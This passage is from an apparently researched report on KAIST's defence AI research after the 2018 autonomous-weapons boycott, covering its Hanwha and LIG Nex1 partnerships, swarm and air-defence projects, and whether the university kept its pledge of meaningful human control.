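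Walsh spoke on 21 June 2018 at a public forum on the engineering, ethics and policy of AI. A KAIST official had told Jun that Walsh would cover the ethical arguments for and against autonomous weapons and the state of the UN talks. The other speakers were Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham and Lee Soo-young of KAIST, according to UnBias, a British research project on algorithmic bias. Korean journalists came to follow up on the boycott, and papers including the Korea Herald covered the event. UnBias did not record what Walsh or his hosts said about the centre, so it is unknown whether anyone asked about the four projects.

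Walsh returned to KAIST for a Times Higher Education summit, held from 2 to 4 April, probably in 2019. He sat on a panel about who is responsible for the ethical development of AI. He had evidently resumed normal relations with the university, as he had said he would, but there is no sign that he inspected any defence work on either visit.

### What became of the centre

The fate of the centre is not publicly known. Hanwha Systems had hoped to finish the four projects by the end of 2018, but neither partner is known to have announced any results or a closure. KAIST's chronology of its defence institute runs to November 2021 and does not mention the centre after October 2017. Little can be inferred from that omission, because the chronology lists mostly agreements, openings and new directors, and no closures.

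Hanwha Systems signed a new agreement with KAIST's Graduate School of AI in August 2020. Lee reported in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* that the company would support research there for three years, test its AI platform jointly with the school, and favour the school's students for internships and jobs. Lee described nothing specifically military in the agreement and did not mention the 2018 centre. The company may have been replacing a centre whose work had ended, or adding another partner within the same university.

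The boycott did not end KAIST's relationship with Hanwha, whatever happened to the 2018 centre. In May 2021, the Hanwha group promised 10 billion won for a space research centre at KAIST, according to Hwang in *Hanwha and KAIST Establish Korea's Largest Private-University Space Research Center*. Hanwha Systems was part of the group's space venture.

### Defence research from 2018 to 2026

KAIST signed a memorandum of understanding with the South Korean navy on 23 May 2018, six weeks after the boycott ended. Such a memorandum usually states an intention to cooperate, and KAIST's chronology does not specify what the two would work on. KAIST opened an Army AI Cooperation Center in March 2019 and agreed that September to share a supercomputer with an army analysis group.

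In 2019 the university also won a seven-year project, the Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center. KAIST's electrical engineering school described the project's purpose only as laying the foundations for core defence technologies and attracting talented researchers. In the same notice, the school announced a six-year laboratory, worth 3.6 billion won, for "clustered" unmanned systems under Professor Hyun Myung. This is probably the "Unmanned Swarm" laboratory that KAIST dates to February 2021 in its chronology. KAIST did not say in the notice or the chronology whether the machines would be armed.

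KAIST made its defence institute permanent in April 2020 and opened the Theatre Defense Research Center that December. According to KAIST's *Research Center*, the defence ministry sponsors the centre, which works on defence of the upper atmosphere and on guidance and control, the methods that steer a missile or other vehicle towards its destination. In *Greetings*, the defence institute contrasts its research with the "conventional development of weapons to meet military demands". That distinction is of limited help here, because fundamental research on a guidance algorithm can also be used in a missile.

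In May 2023 the South Korean army moved its Research Center for Future & Innovation from army headquarters to the KAIST campus. Lee (2023), in *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST*, reported that the centre grew from two divisions to five with the move, including one for manned and unmanned systems and another for AI and cyber operations. An army official said the army had never before placed one of its organisations in a civilian research institution. The centre belongs to the army, so Shin's promise does not cover its work unless KAIST researchers take part. That could easily happen, since the army planned to staff the centre partly with military engineers who held KAIST degrees.

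Two months later Hanwha Aerospace, another company in the Hanwha group, opened its "Autonomy Hub" at KAIST. Researchers there were to help unmanned military vehicles recognise rough terrain, plan a route across it and work out their position when an enemy jams radio signals. They had until the first half of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. Myung, the head of the swarm laboratory, also took part. The work resembles the 2018 navigation project, but is for vehicles on land instead of underwater.

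By then Lee Kwang-hyung had replaced Shin as president. Shin had made his promise on the university's behalf, so it should have still applied after he left, but Lee is not known to have repeated or withdrawn it.

KAIST entered three more defence partnerships in the summer of 2025:

- On 3 July it agreed to set up a research centre for autonomous defence systems with LIG Nex1, a South Korean arms company that makes missiles.
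- On 10 July it joined more than ten universities and AI companies in an agreement with Hanwha Systems. The company wanted to build AI for air defence that analyses threats in real time and helps commanders select weapons, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*.
- It also joined Hanwha Systems, Korea Aerospace Industries and the AI company Funzin in a centre for electronic warfare, which means fighting over the use of radio and radar signals. The partners planned AI that detects, analyses and ranks threats, as reported in Seoul AI Association's *Funzin advances research on electromagnetic-spectrum physical AI technology through strengthened industry–academia cooperation* (2025). The centre is at Korea Aerospace Industries' facility on the KAIST campus, according to Chen, in *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic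 Warfare Research Center*.

KAIST is also to support the Daejeon centre, one of five regional AI centres planned by the defence ministry. The ministry opened the first of the five on 12 October 2026. The Daejeon centre will work on agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks of several steps, Jhoo (2026) reported in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*. The ministry has assigned command and control to a centre in Yongsan and automated target recognition for the air force to one in Yangjae, both in Seoul. Under the published plan, KAIST is not attached to the centre whose work is closest to choosing targets, although AI agents could have many military uses.

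KAIST's role in Hanwha Systems' latest large contract is less clear. On 1 December 2026 the company announced that it would develop AI for the next generation of South Korea's military command system by May 2030. The AI is to combine drone and satellite images, radio speech and radar signals, then recommend weapons and draft operational plans for commanders, as Ryu (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea. Ryu named Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and ITCEN Entec as partners and indicated that there were others. KAIST may be one of them, but there is no evidence that it is. The contract resembles both the 2018 command and decision project and the air defence research that KAIST signed up to in 2025, so KAIST's earlier work could have contributed to it even if the university is not involved now.

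### How the record compares with the promise

Shin had ruled out only autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, so most of the later work is easy to reconcile with his promise. Finding a route across a field or analysing a radar signal does not involve choosing a target. After Russia banned him in 2022, Walsh told Danylenko in the interview *There's one thing Orwell got wrong* that autonomous trucks delivering supplies to contested territory were a good military use of AI.

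AI that recommends weapons is closer to being an autonomous weapon. Hanwha Systems has described a commander as still making the decision. But Walsh warned in an interview with Kim (2025), *AI Expert Professor Toby Walsh*, that when AI works at machine speed, human decisions can become a bottleneck, which creates pressure to remove the human. Air defence is an obvious place for this to happen, because an incoming missile leaves little time to decide. An officer with ten seconds to accept or reject a recommendation may approve it without really judging it. Whether that happens depends mostly on how the armed forces use the software, and KAIST may not control how they use it.

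The hardest case is KAIST's work on swarms, groups of unmanned vehicles that coordinate with one another. KAIST already ran a Defense Intelligent Swarm Systems Research Center, with government support, when it made its 2025 agreement with LIG Nex1. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate on Establishment and Operation*, the company's joint work there includes:

- a software platform for centralised swarms
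- cooperative combat between manned and unmanned systems
- distributed AI for machines that act in the physical world
- uses in surveillance, reconnaissance and interception

LIG Nex1's chief executive said combining the company's unmanned and missile systems with KAIST's AI would "revolutionize the future battlefield". Lee, KAIST's president, said swarms would make combat more efficient and reduce its cost. Neither mentioned human control in these remarks. The phrase "manned-unmanned" implies some human involvement, but a pilot could fly alongside armed drones without approving each drone's targets.

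The type of swarm software also affects how much control an operator has. In a centralised swarm, one system typically assigns tasks to all the vehicles, so an operator could in principle stop them all through it. In a distributed swarm, each vehicle acts on its own sensors and on messages from its neighbours. This can keep the swarm working when an enemy jams the link to base, but it can also make the swarm harder to stop. KAIST and LIG Nex1 are working on both approaches and have not said publicly which they would use for interception or what an operator would be able to do.

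Interception probably means stopping incoming drones or missiles. Suppose twenty hostile drones approach a base. An officer could mark all twenty as targets and order an attack, and the swarm would assign an interceptor to each drone. The swarm would not be an autonomous weapon in this case, because the officer selected the targets. It would be one if it decided which objects were hostile and attacked them without an order. That would break Shin's promise unless a supervisor had meaningful control, which is doubtful if twenty attacks begin at once and the supervisor has only a few seconds to notice that one of the targets is a civilian aircraft.

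An interceptor that chose its own targets without meaningful human control would fall under the wording that both sides had accepted, even if it destroyed only unmanned machines, because neither the boycott letter nor Shin's promise made an exception for weapons aimed at objects. Some people would be less worried by such a weapon. Shin had presented his promise as a refusal to do research "counter to human dignity", and it is hard to see how shooting down an empty drone offends anyone's dignity. Walsh, too, later concentrated on weapons aimed at people. He told Danylenko that machines could be allowed to recognise the profile of a tank, and that the UN could realistically agree to ban AI that identifies, tracks and destroys human targets.

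There is no public evidence that KAIST has built or researched such an interceptor, or broken its promise in any other project, but the published descriptions have too little detail to confirm that it has kept the promise. KAIST could resolve much of the doubt about the swarm centre, without revealing secrets, by explaining who has to approve an attack and whether that person can stop it.

### Who kept watch

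Russell had told Hsu that many signatories wanted to keep an eye on KAIST, but no published check by any of them is known. They may have asked questions privately, but most of the larger projects began a year or more after the boycott, when the issue was no longer in the news. Walsh's web page with the boycott letter has a note explaining why the researchers called off the boycott, but no later assessment of KAIST.

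Walsh declared victory early, writing in *It's not too late to save the world from killer robots*, an April 2018 opinion article, that Shin's response set "a very clear precedent for the future". He referred to "next week's UN meeting", so he was writing before the talks resumed on 9 April and before the researchers formally ended the boycott. He also hoped KAIST would lobby the South Korean government to call for meaningful human control at that meeting. Whether KAIST did so is unknown. In a 2019 New York Times interview, reprinted as The Sunday Guardian's *Toby Walsh, AI expert, is racing to stop the killer robots*, he listed South Korea among the opponents of a treaty, so any lobbying had not persuaded the government to support a ban.

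Walsh did not mention KAIST in that interview, although he described how he became an activist and recalled the 2015 letter. He also did not mention it in *The one job that will disappear by 2062*, an extract on autonomous weapons from his book *2062: The World That AI Made*. In the extract, he again discussed the SGR-A1 sentry gun, which the press release ending the boycott had attributed to Hanwha Systems. He now attributed it to Samsung, but still wrote that it could identify, target and shoot people automatically. The boycott also did not come up in his interview with Danylenko, in which he promoted his later book *Machines Behaving Badly*.

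In March 2025, Kim introduced Walsh to readers as the man who became widely known in South Korea by announcing a boycott of KAIST, though Kim dated the boycott to 2019 rather than 2018. Walsh told Kim that countries needed to ban autonomous weapons and keep meaningful human control over lethal force, but Kim did not ask him whether KAIST had kept its promise.
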